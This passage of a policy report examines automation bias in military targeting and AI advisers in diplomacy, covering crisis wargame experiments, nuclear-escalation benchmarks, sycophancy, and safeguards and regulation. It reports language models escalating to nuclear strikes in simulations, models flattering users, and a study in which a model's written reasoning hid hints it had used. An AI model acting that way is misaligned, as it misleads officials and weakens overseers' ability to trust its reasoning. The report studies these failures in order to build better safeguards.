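Suppose there is a 1% chance that a car carries a bomb, and missing a bomb would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for acting is then 99 ÷ 50, or about 2, which means the evidence must be about twice as likely to appear if there is a bomb as if there isn't. Evidence that weak would raise the chance of a bomb to only about 2%, but acting on it makes sense if that means stopping the car at a checkpoint. If a false alarm would kill as many people as a missed bomb, the threshold rises to 99, and the chance of a bomb would have to reach 50%.

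The threshold that suits a search is therefore far too low for a strike. It is unclear whether the analysts in Kabul reasoned this way, but the risk exists whenever the same team looks for threats and then helps decide whether to attack them.

### Politicised intelligence

No published study appears to compare professional analysts with AI at detecting politicised intelligence. The nearest evidence concerns news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people rated true and false news stories. People rated true stories as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations. They did much better than people do at detecting lies or deepfakes, perhaps because false news is often sensational or comes from a doubtful outlet. Readers of an official assessment have fewer such clues.

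People were more sceptical of stories that did not suit their own political side, whether the stories were true or false, but there was no clear difference in how well they told true from false. If officials behave the same way, a minister who complains that an unwelcome assessment is politicised may only be reacting to its conclusion.

Politicised intelligence is also hard to detect because every sentence in it can be true. A summary that keeps the alarming reports and leaves out the routine ones contains no forgery to detect. An analyst or a language model would need all the reports to notice what is missing.

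Researchers could test fairly cheaply how well human analysts and AI systems detect distorted intelligence. Experienced analysts would write balanced and slanted summaries of the same reports, and researchers would measure how often other analysts and AI systems identified the slanted summaries and how often they wrongly flagged the balanced ones. Half the participants would receive the original reports along with the summaries, and half would receive only the summaries. Comparing the two groups would show how much detection depends on skill and how much on access to the evidence.

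Better detection alone would not have prevented some of the worst failures. With both Curveball and the school at Minab, someone had seen the problem, but the decision-makers did not hear about it.

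## Language models as advisers in diplomacy and crises

A warning can also fail to reach a decision-maker because nobody has time to read it. In 2023 the US State Department produced an average of 6,300 cables (formal reports that diplomats send from their posts) a day, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. Reading a day's cables at two minutes each would take 210 hours. Language models can summarise that much text quickly. Researchers have also begun to test what the models would advise in a crisis.

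### Uses in foreign ministries and security staffs

In 2024 the State Department introduced StateChat, a chatbot that runs on technology from Palantir and Microsoft. By June 2026 it had over 62,000 users, and 98% of American diplomatic posts had adopted it, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. In June 2025 the department announced that StateChat would help choose the officers who sit on promotion panels, as Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reports. A longer version of the story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald adds that staff use it to transcribe notes, draft emails and analyse cables.

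Some of the State Department's AI does purely clerical work. Its *AI Inventory* (2024) includes a bot that enters procurement data. Graviss (2023), then the department's chief data and AI officer, testified to the Senate about a model that helps decide which cables to declassify and said it was over 97% accurate in tests.

Diplomats use AI to prepare speeches and briefings, follow foreign media, translate, and draft bilateral agreements, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025). The Pentagon tested five language models as planners in a simulated conflict in 2023, according to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that developers were building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and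 compare courses of action. There is little public evidence of how often officials take such advice.

Even a summary can shape policy. If it includes a foreign minister's threat of war but omits the ambassador's view that the minister was performing for his colleagues, officials at home may start preparing for a war that the ambassador did not expect.

### Why diplomatic advice is hard to score

Diplomatic reports are often ambiguous even when they are accurate. A president who says he "does not rule out" talks may want them, or may only want to look reasonable while his army advances. By contrast, someone can usually find out whether a building on a target list is a school.

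Feedback is also slow, and sometimes it never comes. If a government responds to a warning by sending troops and no attack follows, the warning may have been false or the troops may have deterred the attack.

Even with perfect information, two experienced diplomats may recommend different policies because one cares more about an alliance and the other about avoiding a war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) say in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* that their test of foreign-policy advice has no correct answers. Without them, nobody can measure how accurate the advice is or count cases of automation bias.

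Researchers can still check parts of the advice by comparing a summary with the original cable, scoring a forecast once events have settled it, and testing whether a recommendation changes when it should not, such as when the same question is asked twice. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes language models that assessed the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict using only the information available at each point. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many actors. The war was still under way when the paper appeared, so some of those judgements may not hold up.

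### The first crisis simulations

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment. Eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same language model, dealt with each other over 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and weighted each level by

score = 2ˣ − 4, for x from 1 to 6

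A de-escalating step scored −2, a non-violent escalation scored 12, and a nuclear strike scored 60. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran ten simulations for each combination.

All five models escalated at the start, even when the scenario began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. They made up 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which ended one justification for a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." However, this version of GPT-4 lacked the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

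The average scores need careful interpretation because five non-violent escalations count as much as one nuclear strike. The models also acted as governments rather than advising them, and all five are now obsolete.

Elbaum and Panter reran the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before choosing cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. The instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

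The result suggests that some of the alarming behaviour came from careless prompting. But a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice, since a country facing invasion may need to make threats, and the experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. If fifty words can make a model much more cautious, an official who wants a confrontation can probably write a similarly short prompt that makes it less cautious.

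### Experts and models in the same wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. Working in 48 teams, the experts played advisers to the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

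The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to human choices by this measure. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let a new AI weapon operate automatically. A model can therefore match human choices on most actions and still differ on one that could start a war.

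The president's instructions were, in order of priority, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Unexpectedly, when the researchers added these instructions to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often and the two newer models chose some of the options for holding fire less often. The models may have given most weight to the first priority, but the experiment did not test the three separately.

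The researchers also had each model write a discussion among team members. The simulated members rarely argued, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Making all the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's decisions. An official who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among advisers would have learned little about how real advisers might disagree.

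### The two CSIS benchmarks

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI used thousands of multiple-choice questions instead of long simulations. Their 2025 benchmark tested seven models on 400 scenarios, with different countries in the same roles. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were more restrained. The models tended to recommend more force when advising the United States and Britain than when advising China and Russia.

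All seven models were also less likely to recommend a major intervention when the list of options included a smaller one. A staff officer who drafts three options for a minister can influence the decision in a similar way, but the minister may wrongly assume that the options listed do not affect a computer's recommendation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In scenarios about escalation, the models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but they recommended threatening it much more often. The combined rate for use and threats ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged across models, this combined rate was 31% when the country seeking advice was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Some of this variation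 between countries may be sensible, because they have different nuclear doctrines.

The researchers asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give that answer all five times on about 44% of prompts (0.85⁵), so the 43% figure is compatible with models that are fairly consistent from one run to the next. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options and left the models' randomness fairly high, and an official could avoid both. But an official who asks only once would not see that another run might produce a different recommendation.

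### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

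| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options involving a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. When one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

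GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the different stories that came with it. However, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in simpler games among four models. War ended 65% of ordinary games, but it ended every game in which the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds. Players have no future cooperation to protect in the final round, so anyone who expects betrayal in that round has a reason to attack earlier.

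GPT-5.2 also appears in the 2026 CSIS benchmark, where its rate of nuclear use was under 2%. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged almost 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest probably arose because Payne's models had to beat an opponent, while the CSIS models each gave one piece of advice about one situation. A ministry that tested a model only with single questions might not discover how the model's advice changes over a long crisis.

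Newer models differ from one another, and it is hard to tell whether they are more cautious than older ones because nearly every experiment used a different game. Models from the same company can look restrained in one test and aggressive in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the CSIS benchmark, while the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 12 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games. Studies from 2024 to 2026 repeatedly found that the choice of model and how people set up the question can change the answer considerably.

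### Sycophancy and leading questions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the test. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three leading models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. They counted sycophancy in 58% of cases, but this figure combines the 44% of cases in which the model moved to a correct answer with the roughly 15% in which it moved to a wrong one. *BrokenMath* (2025), by Ivo Petrov and colleagues, is closer to the problem of a leading question because it asked models to prove statements from competition problems that had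 been altered to make them false. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

These tests work because mathematics problems have right answers. No published study appears to have measured sycophancy in models that advise diplomats. The rate could be higher in diplomacy, because a model can defend many positions on an ambiguous question without saying anything false.

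A leading question can slant an assessment even if the model isn't sycophantic. Suppose that four of twenty accurate reports on a neighbouring army suggest an attack and sixteen describe routine activity, and a minister's aide asks, "What evidence is there that they are preparing to attack?" A good assistant will list the four. The minister then reads a page of accurate but alarming facts, even though nobody has altered the intelligence or pressured an analyst. An official with a chatbot can make this kind of selection in a minute, whereas the KGB's RYAN programme needed a worldwide bureaucracy to collect only the signs its leaders had asked for.

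A sycophantic model adds to the problem by appearing to confirm the official's view. Suppose an official thinks an attack has a 50% chance and tells the model that one is coming. If the model would agree 90% of the time when the official is right and 60% of the time when the official is wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise the probability only to 60%. If an independent colleague would agree 90% of the time when the official is right and 20% of the time when the official is wrong, the colleague's agreement has a ratio of 4.5 and should raise the probability to 82%. An official who gives the model's agreement the same weight as the colleague's will be far too confident. People tend to overestimate how often language models are right, which makes this mistake more likely.

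The 2026 CSIS benchmark offers some reassurance about leading wording. The researchers added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. But the added sentences described the situation rather than the user's opinion, so this was not a test of sycophancy. Models may also be less able to please the user when choosing from a fixed list than when writing a free assessment.

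### The missing experiment on bad intelligence

Few crisis experiments vary the quality of the intelligence. In *The Prompt War* (2025), a language model scored the case for invasion in five kinds of conflict, answering each version 100 times. It gave higher scores when the scenario described victory as likely and public support as strong, although its answers also varied more from run to run. It is reasonable to weigh the odds of victory, but officials tend to exaggerate those odds when their leaders want a war. A model that accepts the exaggerated odds will make a stronger case for invading.

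In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real battles since 1945. They removed 20% to 80% of the tactical information, or added contradictory reports from seemingly credible sources. The models made much worse decisions as more information was removed. This shows that models struggle with poor intelligence, but the scenarios were tactical and no person used the models' advice.

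In a related test with people, Lamparth and colleagues told some expert teams in their wargame that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and told others that it was not. They found no significant effect on the teams' recommendations, but with only 48 teams, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, it is worrying that experts who learned that a system was unreliable did not clearly act on the information.

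None of these experiments gave people a language model as an adviser and varied the intelligence behind its advice. Researchers could do this by giving experienced diplomats a file on a fictional crisis. Half the diplomats would receive balanced reports, and half would receive reports slanted to suggest that an attack was coming. In each half, some would work alone, some would have a language model that answered a neutral question about the file, and some would have one that answered a leading question. The researchers would decide in advance whether the fictional country was preparing to attack, so they could check the diplomats' estimates even if no policy was clearly correct.

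The main result would be how much each assistant increased the effect of the slanted file:

added effect = (slanted − balanced, with the assistant) − (slanted − balanced, alone)

Suppose diplomats working alone put the chance of attack at 30% after reading the balanced file and 50% after reading the slanted one. If diplomats with an assistant put it at 30% and 65%, the assistant would have added 15 percentage points to the effect of the slant. A negative figure would mean that the assistant had helped them discount the slant.

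### Language models as a source of dissent

Language models might also help officials question what their colleagues believe. People in a close group often keep doubts to themselves to preserve agreement, a habit psychologists call groupthink. An official can privately ask a model for the best argument against the minister's plan. After the dismissals of senior American intelligence officials in 2025, that may be easier than asking a subordinate, who has a career to protect. The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand an adversary's fears.

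The experiments give this idea some support. When the CSIS researchers reran some questions with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. Each time, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Much real diplomacy works this way, but the original list had left it out. In Payne's games, Gemini's written reasoning before one final turn mentioned that GPT-5.2's history of bluffing might conceal preparations for a real nuclear strike. Gemini then predicted only a threat, and lost. An official who read the reasoning as well as the forecast would have had a useful warning.

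Consulting several models produces more varied advice on some subjects than on others. In the 2026 benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer was no. The eight models may look like independent advisers when they agree on that question, but they may have been trained on much of the same text. Their agreement would be even weaker evidence if they were all given the same false report about a rival's programme.

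Assigned dissent also has limits. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a person who really disagreed with a group prompted more and better ideas than someone playing devil's advocate. Officials may find a chatbot's objections even easier to dismiss than a human devil's advocate's, since they know it would have argued the other side if asked. Its objections are most useful when they point to something an official can check, such as a cable that contradicts the plan.

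## Which safeguards work

Most safeguards that researchers have tested help people notice when a recommendation conflicts with the evidence in front of them. They are less useful when the evidence is wrong too, because an outdated target record and a recommendation based on it will agree. For intelligence work, the more promising safeguards bring in information from outside the record, but researchers have tested few of these on soldiers or analysts.

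### Training

Warning people about automation bias has had mixed results. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues reported that students taught about the bias followed fewer wrong directives from an automated aid, but missed as many events that the aid did not flag. A year later Mosier, Skitka and others gave professional aircrews similar training and found no effect.

People may learn more from experiencing an automated aid's failures than from hearing about them. In 2008 Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

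People can know the right procedure and still not follow it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote that he had driven past his exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that this was not a recommended use. Kahn and colleagues want qualification standards for users, since drivers often learn what their cars can do by trial and error, but McNeill would have met a standard that tested only knowledge.

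An officer who has trained only on images the software misread will learn to look at the image again, but that may not reveal an error in the intelligence itself. Some exercises should therefore have the software correctly read a record that is wrong, so that the trainee can find the error only by consulting another source. The West Point experiment did not test this skill.

### Asking for a judgement first

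Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that nuclear safety reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own view gradually start to review differently and have trouble noticing the change. The obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI output.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One design asked for an answer before showing the suggestion, another made people wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. This main result combines all three designs, so it does not show how much asking for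 an answer first contributed. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so military staff might look for ways around them.

In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded provisional findings before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Asking people for their own judgment first may therefore make some of them more stubborn without making them better at spotting errors.

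People who make a decision before seeing a machine's advice can still defer to it. Holbrook's participants decided whether to fire before the robot gave its assessment, and most still reversed their decision when the two conflicted. Deciding first probably offers little protection when a person has weak evidence for the decision.

When the intelligence is flawed, asking officers for their own judgment before showing them the software's could make them more confident in a mistake. An officer might conclude from an old target file that a building is a barracks, then see the software reach the same conclusion from the same file. A better version would show the officer a recent image without the old label and ask what the building is. Similarly, examiners in some forensic laboratories describe a mark from a crime scene before they see the suspect's. Nobody appears to have published a test of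 this method on target files.

### Explanations

Romeo and Conti concluded in their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can add to misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users. They were more hopeful about getting users to verify the output themselves.

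Explanations can help when they make an AI's errors easy to find. In five studies published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check.

However, the mazes were accurate. On a false map, a wrong route could have looked perfectly good. Similarly, software might explain that a building stands inside a military compound, beside a barracks and a vehicle park. Every detail could match a 2013 file and make the recommendation more persuasive, even though a school has since moved into the building.

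*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the Pentagon keep readable records of a model's reasoning for audits. These could help investigators, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time. A log of the documents the system retrieved would be more dependable, and would let a reviewer check, for example, whether they were all ten years old.

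### The age and origin of data

Suppose 2% of the buildings on a target list change use each year. The chance that a correct record is still correct after t years is

0.98ᵗ

That is 98% after one year but only 82% after ten. An officer who sees the classification without its date can't make this adjustment.

An experiment with pilots suggests that people can make better decisions when they see a decision aid's level of confidence in its current advice. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter put 30 instructor pilots in a simulator with an aid that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence level for the current advice, updated as it changed. The second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. That aid could calculate when its advice was less certain, but software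 using an outdated record may have no data showing that its confidence level should be lower. No published experiment seems to have tested whether officers make better targeting decisions when they see the age or source of each record.

A screen that shows the wrong date could also falsely reassure its users. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its record, so a recent "last reviewed" date would have been misleading. The screen should instead show the date of the newest evidence about how people use the building, and the number of original sources rather than the number of reports.

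Dates and source labels do little against a competent forger, who can give a planted document a recent date and a plausible origin. They also won't reveal that an official selected reports for political reasons if the screen lists only the reports that were selected.

### Automatic alerts

An alert can flag a record because it is old or because it conflicts with another source. Suppose 30 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and the two kinds of alert perform as follows.

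| Alert | Records flagged | Wrong records flagged | Wrong records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is over five years old | 600 | 27 | 3 |
| Another source conflicts with the record | 60 | 20 | 10 |

These invented figures illustrate a real trade-off. Reviewers would have to investigate about 22 age alerts to find one error, compared with three conflict alerts, and would probably soon start dismissing the age alerts.

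People in other fields routinely disregard alerts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, although many of those overrides may have been justified. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, had kept his hands off the wheel despite multiple alerts. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent, and within months regulators were investigating the update too. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders also disregarded alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

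Reviewers may take conflict alerts more seriously, but they may then assume that a record without an alert is sound. In the example, ten wrong records would pass without an alert. Palantir's added checks in Maven carry this risk. Software could reduce it by distinguishing "recent sources agree" from "no recent source found", since the absence of an alert can mean either.

An opponent can also exploit conflict alerts. Iran could create a website for a fictitious school and list a real military headquarters as its address. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate, and an officer who automatically removed every flagged target could spare real military targets by mistake.

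### A second reviewer

A second person at the same screen adds little protection against automation bias. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that pairs of students missed as many events that the automation failed to report, and followed as many of its wrong directives, as students working alone. In the 2001 study with professional aircrews, the bias persisted, and on-screen prompts to verify the automated information had no effect.

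A reviewer needs information from outside the record to catch an error in it. In a commentary on decision-support systems, the ICRC recommends designs that let users check an output against another source. It also argues that a commander who relies on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all the available information. An army could do this by giving a second reviewer the location, current imagery and local records, but not the old target file.

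This safeguard is supported mainly by arithmetic and by cases such as the 1979 missile alert, when officers contacted the radar stations directly. No experiments have tested it on target files, but it should work against more kinds of flawed intelligence than the other safeguards, because a separate source can expose outdated, incomplete or planted information. It is weakest against politicised intelligence when both reviewers answer to the same leader and know which conclusion that leader wants.

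The usual objection to checking each target is the time it takes. Half an hour for each of 1,000 targets is 500 hours, or a full day's work for about 63 people. No headquarters wants to spare that many people on the first day of a war. But many first-day targets are fixed sites that have been on file for years, so staff can check them in peacetime and again shortly before a strike. There is less time to check mobile targets, although the intelligence about them is usually newer.

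### Planted errors

Airport X-ray screens occasionally show fake images of weapons, which keeps security staff alert and tests whether they are looking. People often miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

An armed force could add files with known errors to a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. This addresses complacency and also measures it, which training certificates and approval signatures cannot do. A precise estimate requires a fair number of files. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Catching 60 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%.

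Test files planted to check reviewers would need to contain outdated records, repeated sources and slanted summaries as well as misread images. Otherwise reviewers could score well while missing the errors that matter most. They might also learn to recognise the test files.

A planted target could also reach someone with a weapon, much as exercise data reached NORAD's live warning system in 1979. Running the tests on a separate copy of the system would be safer, though reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care.

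### American rules

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the directive was still in effect in May 2026 and that it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

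The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones that point out possible targets to an operator. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that it does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. On their reading, the directive would not apply if an officer chose a target from Maven's list and assigned an ordinary missile to it, however much the software had influenced the choice.

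One proposal would add decision-support systems to the directive and require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, with a named person accountable for each engagement. There is some evidence that accountability helps. Another experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, also published in 2000, found less automation bias among students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer accountable for the number of targets processed would have a very different incentive. Reviews at every stage would help only if at least one of them used new evidence.

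More than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. These states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and a state can satisfy the training provision without showing that the training reduces errors.

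Congress has concentrated on testing and disclosure. The defence act for fiscal 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing in the meantime. In the bill for fiscal 2027, the House provision on the Minab report would give lawmakers a chance to find out whether target vetting took place, but it would not by itself require vetting before future strikes.

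### The UN talks and the ICRC's proposals

Since 2024 a group of government experts in Geneva has worked on rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called on states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". It also called for operator training, realistic testing and understandable interfaces.

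The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability might have helped investigators follow an error back to an old record. Human Rights Watch does not list the automation-bias clause among the deletions, but the clause may still have been removed.

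Even strong rules on autonomous weapons might not cover most decision support. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes a report that describes such a system as a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. Software that proposes a target for an officer to approve does not do all of this by itself. But the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in the article that sensors and analytical software might count as components if they can feed data to an autonomous weapon. The rules could then cover a program in one network but not in another.

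The United States has resisted the phrase "human control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March American negotiators proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith alone would be a poor safeguard against automation bias, because an officer who believes a false recommendation is usually sincere. "Care" could do more if it required officers to look for contrary evidence.

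In November the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty.

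In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The experts left this proposal out, but it would be useful for decision support too. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may be back in ordinary use by the time a weapon strikes it. An army could use the same distinction to decide which targets need the most checking, and require recent, independent evidence for any target whose status depends on how people are using it, which would include most buildings.

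### Changing the organisation

A rule requiring human approval can produce a signature without scrutiny. In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

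Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a person's presence is a poor measure of safety. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely, so requiring direct human control there would lead to deaths. The comparison with targeting is limited, because the aircraft's computer uses current sensor readings while a targeting system may use a record made years ago. But Kahn is right about human presence, and she thinks armed forces are well placed to improve safety because they control their users' training and procedures.

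The EU's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, has a rule on automation bias that stops at awareness. It requires providers of high-risk AI to enable human overseers to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this requirement is hard to enforce and puts too little responsibility on the organisations that use the systems. Those organisations largely control workload and deadlines.

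A military command could limit the number of targets each reviewer handles in a day, and lower the limit if reviewers miss too many errors planted to test them. It could also make vetting compulsory and give a named officer the job of keeping fixed-site records current. These measures would slow some strikes, so commanders would need a way to shorten the checks when troops are under fire. That exception should be narrow, because staff in a hurry will be tempted to use it for every strike.

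Staff also need to be able to object. In 2018, after the inquiry into the Iraq war, Britain's defence ministry published *The Good Operation*, a handbook that encourages anyone involved in planning to offer a reasonable challenge. It also recommends red teams, groups that look for weaknesses in a plan. A handbook can't do much if officers expect to lose their jobs for bringing bad news, and the American dismissals of 2025 gave them reason to worry.

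A red team may never see the important files if it works too far from the planners, and may come to share their assumptions if it works too closely with them. A red team would have more influence if it could delay approval of a doubtful target until someone produced new evidence, a power that Central Command's civilian-harm specialists did not have.
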